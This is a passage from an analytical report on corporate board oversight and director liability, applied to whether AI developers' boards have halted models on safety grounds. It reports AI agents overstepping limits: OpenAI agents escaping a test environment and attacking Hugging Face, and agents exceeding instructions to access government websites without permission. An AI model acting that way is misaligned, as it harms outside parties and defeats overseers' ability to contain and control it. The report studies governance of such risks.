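3. Attribute any higher rate further down the ranking to poor performance. In the bottom tenth, about 18% leave each year.

By this method, poor performance explains 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best companies, gives a main estimate of 55%. Both figures are at least about twice the share that most earlier studies classed as forced. But both include chief executives who gave up without any push from the board, so they aren't direct replacements for the earlier counts of firings. Boards are probably more active than the official record suggests, but nobody has established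 by how much.

Michael Weisbach's 1988 study of chief executives' resignations found a stronger link between poor results and departure at companies where outside directors dominated the board. This is one of the older reasons for thinking that board independence matters, although he studied resignations at US companies some forty years ago.

Boards respond above all to recent results. Jenter and Lewellen found that departures depend on results from the last three or four years and hardly at all on older ones. Boards also punish chief executives for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 1,590 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2001. When an industry's performance fell from the upper quartile to the lower, the chance of a forced departure rose by about half, even though no chief executive controls an industry. A board that judges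 by outcomes might also credit a manager for a risky decision that happened to turn out well.

Research on misconduct is the most relevant to safety because it covers how boards respond to evidence of wrongdoing as well as to poor returns. Jenter and Lewellen followed 412 chief executives who were in office at the end of a period of misconduct that later came to light. The cases involved misleading accounts, shareholder lawsuits and share options with falsified dates. Over the next five years, 21% of these chief executives left each year, compared with 12% in other years. In their model, misconduct raised the yearly chance of a performance-related departure from 6.2% to 16.5%.

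But misconduct had no significant effect on departures at companies whose shares were doing very well. Jenter and Lewellen conclude that boards seem willing to forgive misconduct when performance is high enough. A non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect, and the misconduct studied was financial. Still, if boards treat safety warnings the same way, the most successful companies would be the least likely to act on them.

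Shareholders can also prompt a board to act. The yearly chance of a performance-related departure rose from 6.3% to 11.9% around the time an activist investor bought a large stake, and to 10.1% around large sales by institutional investors. The same bad news may have prompted both the investors and the directors to act, so these figures don't prove that shareholder pressure caused the departures.

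### Which directors object

Counting outside directors may be a poor way to measure a board's independence. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) instead measures *co-option*, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. As co-option rises, the chief executive's pay rises and his job depends less on the company's performance. The company also invests more, and CFA Institute (2015) explains in its digest of the study that co-opted boards are more likely to approve investments he recommends.

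Even independent directors generally monitored management less closely if they were appointed after the chief executive arrived. The share of directors who were independent and already on the board at that point predicted a board's monitoring better than the usual measure of independence. The share of directors appointed after the chief executive arrived rises the longer the chief executive stays, and good chief executives tend to stay longer, so researchers have to distinguish lenient boards from those with little to complain about.

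Co-option may even be useful. *The bright side of co-opted boards* links it to more innovation, because managers who don't fear for their jobs can take on projects that might fail. That freedom is less reassuring when a failed project could hurt outsiders. There is also evidence that companies with more co-opted directors commit more misconduct, particularly environmental and workplace violations.

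In the Chinese records, the directors most likely to object were lawyers and people who already had a strong public reputation. Chairmen and chief executives of other companies were the least likely, as were directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as a shared home town, university or former employer.

Dissenters were reappointed less often than their colleagues (44.6% compared with 55.6%), but Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained seats on other boards. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese companies, found no such benefit in the long run and noted that controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat. It remains unclear whether dissent is good for a director's career.

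Some directors stay quiet because they misread their colleagues. For a 2005 article, which Stanford Social Innovation Review summarises, James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors at more than 200 midsized US public companies. They studied *pluralistic ignorance*, in which hardly anyone in a group supports a course of action but everyone assumes that the others do. Directors who doubted a failing strategy underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts, so they said less and the company kept the strategy. This can happen even if nobody fears punishment, which might help to explain the quiet votes in Israel. The findings depend on directors having answered the survey candidly about their own doubts.

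There is less evidence on whether better-informed directors dissent more. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* found that Chinese directors dissent more when they are well connected to other companies' boards. These connections give directors another source of information but also more of a reputation to protect, and it is hard to tell which explains the dissent. In the Israeli minutes, each additional director at a meeting raised the likelihood of disagreement with the chief executive by about 20%. This may be because more people bring more knowledge, but they also bring more opinions.

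A director who learns of a problem can also leave. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a Chinese securities law that sharply raised the penalties for directors who fail to detect false accounts. Resignations rose, especially at companies where false accounts were more likely. Many who resigned had first dissented on a financial-reporting proposal. Higher penalties may therefore make directors more alert but also lead the worried ones to leave the riskiest companies.

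### Four predictions about boards

Together, these studies suggest four predictions that anyone with access to a board's records could test:

1. **Dissent is rare.** Boards should formally refuse no more than a few per cent of management's proposals. A board that turned down one in ten would be a clear exception. Drafts and minutes make a better test than votes, because they show whether a proposal changed after directors questioned it.

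2. **Dissent follows bad results.** Boards should act after losses, scandals or a falling share price, and should be slow to act on a warning while the company is thriving. A board that halted a profitable plan because of a private warning, before anything had gone wrong in public, would count against this.

3. **Dissent rises with independent information.** Directors who hear from staff, auditors or outside experts should object more often than directors who hear only from the chief executive. This prediction rests more on theory than on data. It is also awkward to test, since directors who are inclined to object probably go looking for more information in the first place.

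4. **Dissent falls with dependence on the chief executive.** Directors should object less if he chose them, can influence their reappointment or has personal ties to them. The effect may be modest, because the Israeli directors depended on him for none of their seats and still refused only about one proposal in forty.

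## When does the law hold directors responsible for not intervening?

A director who goes along with whatever the chief executive proposes usually breaks no law. Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are incorporated, gives directors wide freedom to trust management. They risk liability mainly if they decide without informing themselves, or if they make no real attempt to watch over the company. (xAI's parent, SpaceX, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware cases don't bind its directors.)

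### The business judgment rule

Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not judge whether a decision was wise if the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. The rule covers a board that halts a release as well as one that allows it. In November 2026, CLS Blue Sky Blog listed a report that a Delaware court had applied the rule to protect directors who fired a chief executive. Delaware's corporate code also protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and experts tell them, so directors can often lawfully defer to them.

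In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule did not protect directors who had been grossly negligent in informing themselves before they approved a sale. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar company Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share. His board approved the sale in about two hours, based on his 20-minute talk, without reading the merger agreement or seeing a valuation. The court ruled against the directors even though they had received no warning and the price was well above the market price.

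The case frightened directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies waive directors' liability for damages for carelessness. Most large companies did so. Directors who approved an AI model as hastily today would probably pay nothing unless they had acted in bad faith, which no waiver can cover.

### From Caremark to McDonald's

The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it is less help to directors who made none because they never heard about the problem. The *oversight duty* applies to those directors.

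The duty takes its usual name from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had made payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and a federal prosecution cost it about $250 million. Lawyers had told the directors that the payments were contestable but lawful, and the company had an ethics guide and internal audits. The judge, William Allen, thought the shareholders' claim against the directors was weak and approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure it receives information about legal compliance.

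*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned a bank that paid $50 million after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. No warning had reached the board, which had set up procedures, put staff in charge of them and received periodic reports. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the claim and confirmed a two-part test. Directors are liable if they:

1. completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or
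2. set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a *red flag*, a serious warning of trouble.

Both parts require bad faith, so directors aren't liable just because their system for hearing about risks works badly. A judge later dismissed a claim against the directors of General Motors, whose cars had killed customers, because the board had such a system.

According to the shareholder's complaint in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the board of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had no system for monitoring food safety. Three people died after the bacterium listeria contaminated the company's ice cream. Inspectors had found contamination hazards at its plants since 2009, and tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Management knew, but the board heard only that a sanitation audit had gone well. The directors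 met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas officials reported listeria in Blue Bell samples, but nobody told them about it. A recall began four days later. The directors left the response to management, and in March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

A lower court had dismissed the claim. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals and outside audits, and that the government inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the claim because these measures gave information to managers, but nothing required managers to pass it on to the board. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. Since Blue Bell sold essentially one product, the court called food safety "essential and mission critical" and held that directors must at least try to set up a system for monitoring such a risk.

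Boeing's directors got a warning in October 2018, when a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports, and after the crash it accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the court let the claim proceed on both parts of the test, because the directors allegedly had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and ignored red flags after it. The directors then settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*), which their insurers paid.

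The McDonald's case of 2023 extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run a company day to day. Staff had complained for years of sexual harassment, and workers in several cities had walked out. The head of human resources allegedly ignored the problem and harassed employees himself. The court held that officers must watch for red flags within their own areas and report them upwards. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded by hiring consultants, revising policies and improving training.

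In a 2025 ruling on the drug company Teligent, a Delaware court allowed claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had allegedly kept regulatory problems from the board. It dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose job did not cover such matters (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). By the same reasoning, a head of safety at an AI developer who kept an alarming test result from the directors could be liable even if the directors were not. Making officers liable in this way may do more to get warnings to a board than any threat to the directors.

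### Why the duty mostly bites after harm

In these oversight cases, shareholders sued only after people had died, the company had paid a large penalty or a scandal had broken. This is largely because an oversight claim is a *derivative suit*, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually to recover money that the directors' failure cost it. If nothing has gone wrong, the company has lost little or nothing. Shareholders also need the board's records to show what it knew, and few have a reason to ask for them before a disaster. Since 2025 they can usually get only formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for directors.

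An alarming test result that reaches the board can be a red flag just as a crash can. But if no harm follows, outsiders may never learn that the directors ignored it.

Even after a disaster, oversight claims rarely reach trial. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings only allowed the cases to continue, and the judges had to assume that the allegations were true. An $8 billion case against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025. In an article for CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes it as perhaps the first oversight claim involving a public company's director to do so. The parties settled on the second day.

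### Is model safety "mission critical"?

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how broadly the existing cases apply, and most write about companies that use AI rather than companies that build it.

On the wider view, the duty grows with the importance of the risk. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues this, and Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* likewise uses the Blue Bell and Boeing cases to argue that boards can't stay passive about a mission-critical risk. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* adds that scattered oversight by operating staff is not enough. These arguments are stronger for a developer than for a bank that uses a chatbot. Models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, as ice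 cream was for Blue Bell, and both companies have published frameworks about catastrophic risks, so their directors could hardly claim that the subject had never come up. Alphabet and Meta have large businesses besides their models, so it is less clear that model risks are mission-critical for them.

The narrower view starts from a case about SolarWinds, a software company whose alleged security weaknesses let hackers reach its customers. NACD's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the court treated cybersecurity as an ordinary business risk. Failing to oversee such a risk supports an oversight claim only if the failure violates *positive law*, meaning an actual legal requirement. The situation looks similar when criminals misuse an AI model to attack a hospital. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) describes a newer ruling, on the financial firm B. Riley, in which the court limited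 directors' oversight duty to the company's internal compliance systems and excluded misconduct by third parties.

Boeing shareholders sued again after a door plug failed on one of the company's jets in 2024. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, reports that the judge who had allowed the earlier claims dismissed the new ones in August 2026. Boeing's board had created a safety committee in 2019, which makes it much harder to argue that the directors had no system for overseeing safety.

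New AI laws weaken the SolarWinds objection. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a board that knowingly let its company violate one would be ignoring a breach of positive law, provided the framework was clear enough to violate.

### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

The argument that the duty covers a disaster no model has yet caused rests on the first part of the test. Directors breach the duty when they fail to try to set up a reporting system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet and they have not ignored a specific warning. In the Blue Bell case, the judges looked at what the board had done before anyone died.

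However, there would be little loss to recover in a suit brought before the disaster, and a court might treat an unprecedented risk as one more uncertainty for directors to weigh. The duty also protects the company, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. In the Blue Bell opinion, the judges acknowledged that the duty "may not require as much as some commentators wish", citing John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon's work on systemic harms among other writings.

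The wider view seems right about reporting, and the narrower one about intervention. Suppose three developers release the same model, each of them causes a disaster, and shareholders sue:

- The first board had no way of hearing about safety tests. Its position is close to Blue Bell's, and the claim has a fair chance of going ahead.
- The second board read a report that put the risk of disaster at 5%, questioned management for an hour and approved the release. It is probably safe from liability, however bad the decision was.
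- The third board knew that the release would violate the company's framework, and so SB 53, and let it go ahead anyway. It is in the most danger, because Delaware law doesn't let directors knowingly break the law for profit.

The oversight duty can push a board to learn about dangers but rarely requires it to stop them. Developers whose frameworks barely mention a board risk committee would therefore want board minutes showing that their directors had some other way of hearing about risks.

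### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Directors of an ordinary company can put safety first if they can connect it to the company's long-term value. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't need that connection, so they have a better defence if shareholders complain about a costly delay.

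Directors have almost as much freedom not to intervene as they have to intervene. The statute treats the balancing duty as met if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's November 2026 share price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Many funds could afford that, but the investors most likely to sue may want more releases.

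### OpenAI's commitments of October 2025

OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets them consider only the company's mission to benefit humanity on safety matters, not shareholders' returns or "any other interest". California agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring on these terms, and Delaware obtained largely the same ones.

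The memorandum also requires a contract giving the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. That right may cover training as well as releases, because the committee oversees both development and deployment practices. But the committee's exact authority depends on a September 2024 board resolution, which was still unpublished when Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called for its release.

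Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates and former OpenAI staff who had opposed the restructuring, considered the terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but saw several weaknesses. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the business's board at the time, so the same people had to switch loyalties depending on which board was meeting. The nonprofit had a year to add a second director who served only on its board. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the business's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit also receives extra shares if the business's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed.

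The mission-only rule limits directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director who approves a risky model to raise next quarter's revenue would violate the rule, but one who approves it out of a sincere belief that humanity benefits if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals would not. An enforcer would have to prove which reason the director had.

### Who could take directors to court?

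| Who could act | On what grounds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of a Delaware developer | Oversight failure | They must show bad faith, and any damages go to the company |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation with a large enough stake | Failure to balance the required interests | Directors' wide discretion |
| An administrator acting for a bankrupt developer, as at Teligent | Oversight failure | The company must fail first |
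| Delaware's attorney general | Breach of duty by directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, or of its commitments | She must learn what the directors decided, and why |
| California's attorney general | Breach of the memorandum, in San Francisco's Superior Court, or of charity law | The same |

People harmed by a model can sue the developer, but they generally can't sue its directors for breaching their duty of oversight, because the directors owe that duty to the company.

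The attorneys general are the only enforcers in the table whose job is to represent the public, and Not For Private Gain argues that they could act if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. The memorandum does not give California the power to stop a release directly. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain changes, such as a change of control or mission, but it need not announce a new model in advance. Senior executives must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, so a model could be on sale for months before it came up at a meeting. Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached its important decisions. Without them, an official who suspected a commercial motive would have to rely largely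 on the directors' own recollections.

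## Have the boards of AI developers overruled management on safety?

OpenAI's board has overruled management on safety, but its boldest attempt failed when Sam Altman, the chief executive it dismissed in November 2023, returned five days later. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since made two formal requests to delay a model, but the public doesn't know which models or why. No case has come to light at Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI of directors or trustees stopping management from doing something on safety grounds.

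Boards deliberate in private, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The table covers the short public record and also includes a decision that OpenAI's management made itself.

| Episode | Trigger | Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Directors stopped trusting what Altman told them | The board dismissed him | He returned after five days |
| OpenAI, between May 2024 and May 2026 | Unknown | The SSC formally requested two delays | Management did not push back, according to the committee's chair |
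| Anthropic, February 2026 | A new safety policy without the pledge to pause | No known objection from the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The pledge went |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face | The SSC took on oversight of the investigation | No order from the committee is public |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Management held the model back | OpenAI did not release it as planned |

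### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

In 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman. Their announcement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples and didn't mention any particular model.

More details emerged under oath in spring 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the company's charitable purpose. The jury watched a recorded deposition by Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had fired Altman. She spoke of "buckets of concerns", which Piedmont Exedra lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us,"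 she said.

The board seems to have acted more out of concern about the information it was getting than about any particular model. Part-time directors relied on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was building and how the company had tested it. If they couldn't believe him, they couldn't judge whether a release was safe. McCauley added that doubts about the board's oversight of the business were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

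Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the most specific safety allegation at the trial, which was that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. He was giving an opinion on facts Molo had asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that Altman skipped a review.

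Molo also told Altman that McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, had accused him of lying about OpenAI's safety processes. This is again a lawyer's summary, and the judge reminded jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Altman conceded "a breakdown of trust" with the board but denied trying to deceive it, and attributed the affair to misunderstandings.

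On May 18, 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims. No court has ruled on whether Altman misled the board or avoided a safety review.

### Why the dismissal lasted five days

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return.

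By then the directors had poor options. If they refused to take Altman back, much of OpenAI might have re-formed inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have had no say. A director who still distrusted him could reasonably have concluded that his return was better for safety than losing the company. The vague announcement can't have helped, because it gave employees little reason to side with the board against a chief executive they liked.

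The dismissal did not change any known decision about a model, and it may have left the board weaker. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the two directors who left. But six months later OpenAI announced the SSC, which gave the board a way to object to a release without firing anyone.

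### Two requests for delay

By February 2025, the committee could delay a major release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. Altman sat on the committee at first but stepped down in 2024. The chair, Zico Kolter, told O'Brien that the attorneys general's October 2025 terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

In that interview, Kolter declined to say whether it had ever used them. He answered in May 2026, when he testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript in a September assessment of how OpenAI has kept its commitments. He testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

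His testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee:

- which models it delayed, and for how long
- what it had seen that worried it
- whether the developers changed anything before release
- whether managers wanted to go ahead, or were already minded to wait
- whether either request came before he declined to answer in November 2025

The last of these affects how to interpret silence elsewhere. If one or both requests came before the interview, the committee had been intervening even though it looked inactive from outside.

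Kolter was under oath, so he is very unlikely to have invented a delay. But OpenAI called him to rebut the claim that it put profit first, and he testified that this had not been his experience. He had good reason to mention the committee's interventions, but little reason to mention any that management had resisted or that the committee had considered and dropped.

The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee only asks for delays they can easily accept. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "compliant" with the commitment that the committee can require safeguards and halt releases, and cites this testimony. That rating seems generous, because Kolter described requests, and management's acceptance of a request doesn't show whether it would obey an order it wanted to refuse.

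### What the committee did about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed inside a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had already made safety decisions about how to test an unreleased model, how closely to supervise it and how soon to resume after finding that agents were getting out. On June 27, the staff responding to suspicious activity advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

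The committee's authority is clearest over releases, and none of these decisions was about one. OpenAI has said the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain says the public does not know whether the committee played any part before then, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

If the committee knew about the escapes and let testing continue, it either judged the risk acceptable or deferred to managers who did. If it didn't know, it was in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors before the listeria recall, and a stronger power to halt testing would have made no difference.

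Little information may reach the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive in September. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company, so the committee depends on the company it oversees for most of what it knows.

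In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave critics more to worry about at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Lawyers had asked him whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and it doesn't do research. But he didn't mention that the nonprofit has a committee that can halt the company's releases.

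The rules the committee would use to check decisions were also out of date. OpenAI promises to review its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old. It did not reflect the powers that the attorneys general had negotiated for the committee. It also set out no safeguards for models with "critical" capability, its highest level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level.

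*Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, says that with the right tools its Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Two weeks earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had said it would update the framework. If the committee had asked for that update before the attack, OpenAI did not provide it in time.

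In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version that largely covers models used outside the company. OpenAI risks a fine under SB 53 for violating this document, but perhaps not for violating only the fuller first one. A director who objects to a dangerous internal test may therefore have weaker legal support than one who objects to a release.

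Not For Private Gain is partisan, and it infers weak oversight partly from a lack of public evidence, but its scoring is fairly restrained. Of 20 commitments, it rates five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because there is no public information to check them against. It rates three as potentially non-compliant, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters and the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff. California has since gone further with the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company and alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.

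### A second independent director and an overdue answer

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it announced Paul Christiano on September 9. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. He has also advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He sits on the SSC and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026).

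Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says that neither the industry nor OpenAI is on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. He calls the percentages subjective, and they are about AI in general, so they don't imply a halt to any particular release. But he now sits on the committee, and a director who starts from a high estimate of the risk needs less evidence to object.

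*OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, says OpenAI met only the letter of its commitment, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. The complaint is fair for the full board but weaker for the committee, where Christiano joins Kolter as a second member without a seat on the company's board. Christiano asks people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

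So far they can't verify much about the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by mid-September, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. OpenAI's commitments also require a yearly public report on progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published the first, due around the end of October 2026, when Not For Private Gain wrote in September.

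Not For Private Gain calls for that report to state when the committee has delayed a model, what staff and money it has, and when it learned of the escapes. It also asks for the contract wording that defines a "safety and security" decision, since the committee's right of approval covers only such decisions. OpenAI could provide most of this without revealing technical details about its models.

### Anthropic's directors and trustees

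Anthropic has had no equivalent of the Altman dismissal or the two requests for delay. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has appointed directors, but neither the trust nor the board is known to have blocked or delayed a model.

Anthropic's board and trust had their best-documented chance to object in February 2026, when the company rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Both should have had a say, because changes to the previous policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. No objection from either has become public. They may well have agreed with management, since a company that pauses alone can hand the lead to less careful rivals, or they may just have deferred to it.

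Losing the pledge could make later objections harder. Under the old policy, a trustee who wanted a pause could point to a written commitment and ask why Anthropic wasn't keeping it. Under the new policy, she has to persuade her colleagues that her judgment of the danger is better than management's.

On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the trust's power is also limited because the founders and employees can together overrule it. That would give the people whose work the trust is supposed to check a formal way to reverse its decisions, whereas OpenAI's employees and investors reversed their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees might never use this power, but trustees who planned to replace the directors over a safety dispute would have to consider how the staff would react.

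The board's safety and risk committee could make the board more likely to intervene, because it brings safety closer to the directors' regular work, but it has no public record of interventions yet. Anthropic withdrew a model in June 2026 in response to a government order.

### When management stops itself

The largest publicly known halts at OpenAI in 2026 came from management. In August, as Astra approached the critical level, the company paused some of its training and testing until it could move the work to more secure systems. In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission.

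CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI then chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's researchers and mentions no role for the board or the SSC.

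These decisions are evidence that AI developers will sometimes stop a profitable model without an outsider forcing them to. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which OpenAI says the September pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI is the only source for that claim, but a company that stops training its best models while competitors carry on presumably loses some ground.

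But management didn't decide in isolation. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, and announced this the day before AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump in Washington. It may also have expected the SSC to object. Chinese managers seem to hold back proposals that they expect directors to reject, and OpenAI's managers could do the same. In that case the committee would have influenced the decision without taking any action that could be recorded.

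Management is also free to end a voluntary halt. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, and it said the September pause would end once the company was confident it had additional safeguards. The SSC could insist on checking that judgment, but whether it did is confidential.

### How the four predictions fare

Research on ordinary boards suggests that directors rarely dissent, that they do so after bad results, and that they dissent more when they have independent information and less when they depend on the chief executive. The few cases from AI developers, nearly all at one company, can't confirm these patterns, but they can show where the predictions look doubtful.

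The first prediction, that dissent is rare, can't be tested without knowing how many releases the SSC has reviewed. Two requests for delay in about two years would be 10% of 20 releases, far above the Israeli boards' refusal rate of about 2.5%, but only 2% of 100 releases, which is close to that rate. A delay is also milder than a refusal. Kolter most often describes questions that slowed a release down, which is much like what the Israeli boards did.

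The second prediction fails in the most famous case. OpenAI was thriving in November 2023. ChatGPT was a year old, Microsoft had invested $10 billion that year and the public had seen no disaster. The directors acted on private warnings about a successful chief executive, which ordinary boards rarely do. The reversal fits the research better, since his success was largely why he was so hard to remove. The SSC's role in the Hugging Face case also fits, because the only publicly known part of it began after the harm.

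The evidence fits the expectation that boards are more likely to act when they have information independent of management. In 2023 senior leaders brought their complaints to the board, so it did not have to rely on Altman's word, and it acted. Before the Hugging Face attack, the committee had no identifiable staff of its own, and there is no sign that it acted. But nobody knows what the committee had heard, so this comparison could easily be misleading.

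The directors' dependence on the chief executive also fits the expected pattern. McCauley joined the board in 2018, the year before Altman became chief executive, so she did not owe him her seat. Today everyone on the nonprofit's board except Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, joined when Altman returned or later. A board with so many directors who joined under him should be less inclined to challenge him than the one that fired him.

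Business ties could have a similar effect. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors in office before Christiano arrived, including Altman, had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July lead banks that are OpenAI customers. But the SSC asked for its two delays after most of the board had changed, so new directors are evidently willing to make at least some requests.

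### Where AI developers differ from ordinary companies

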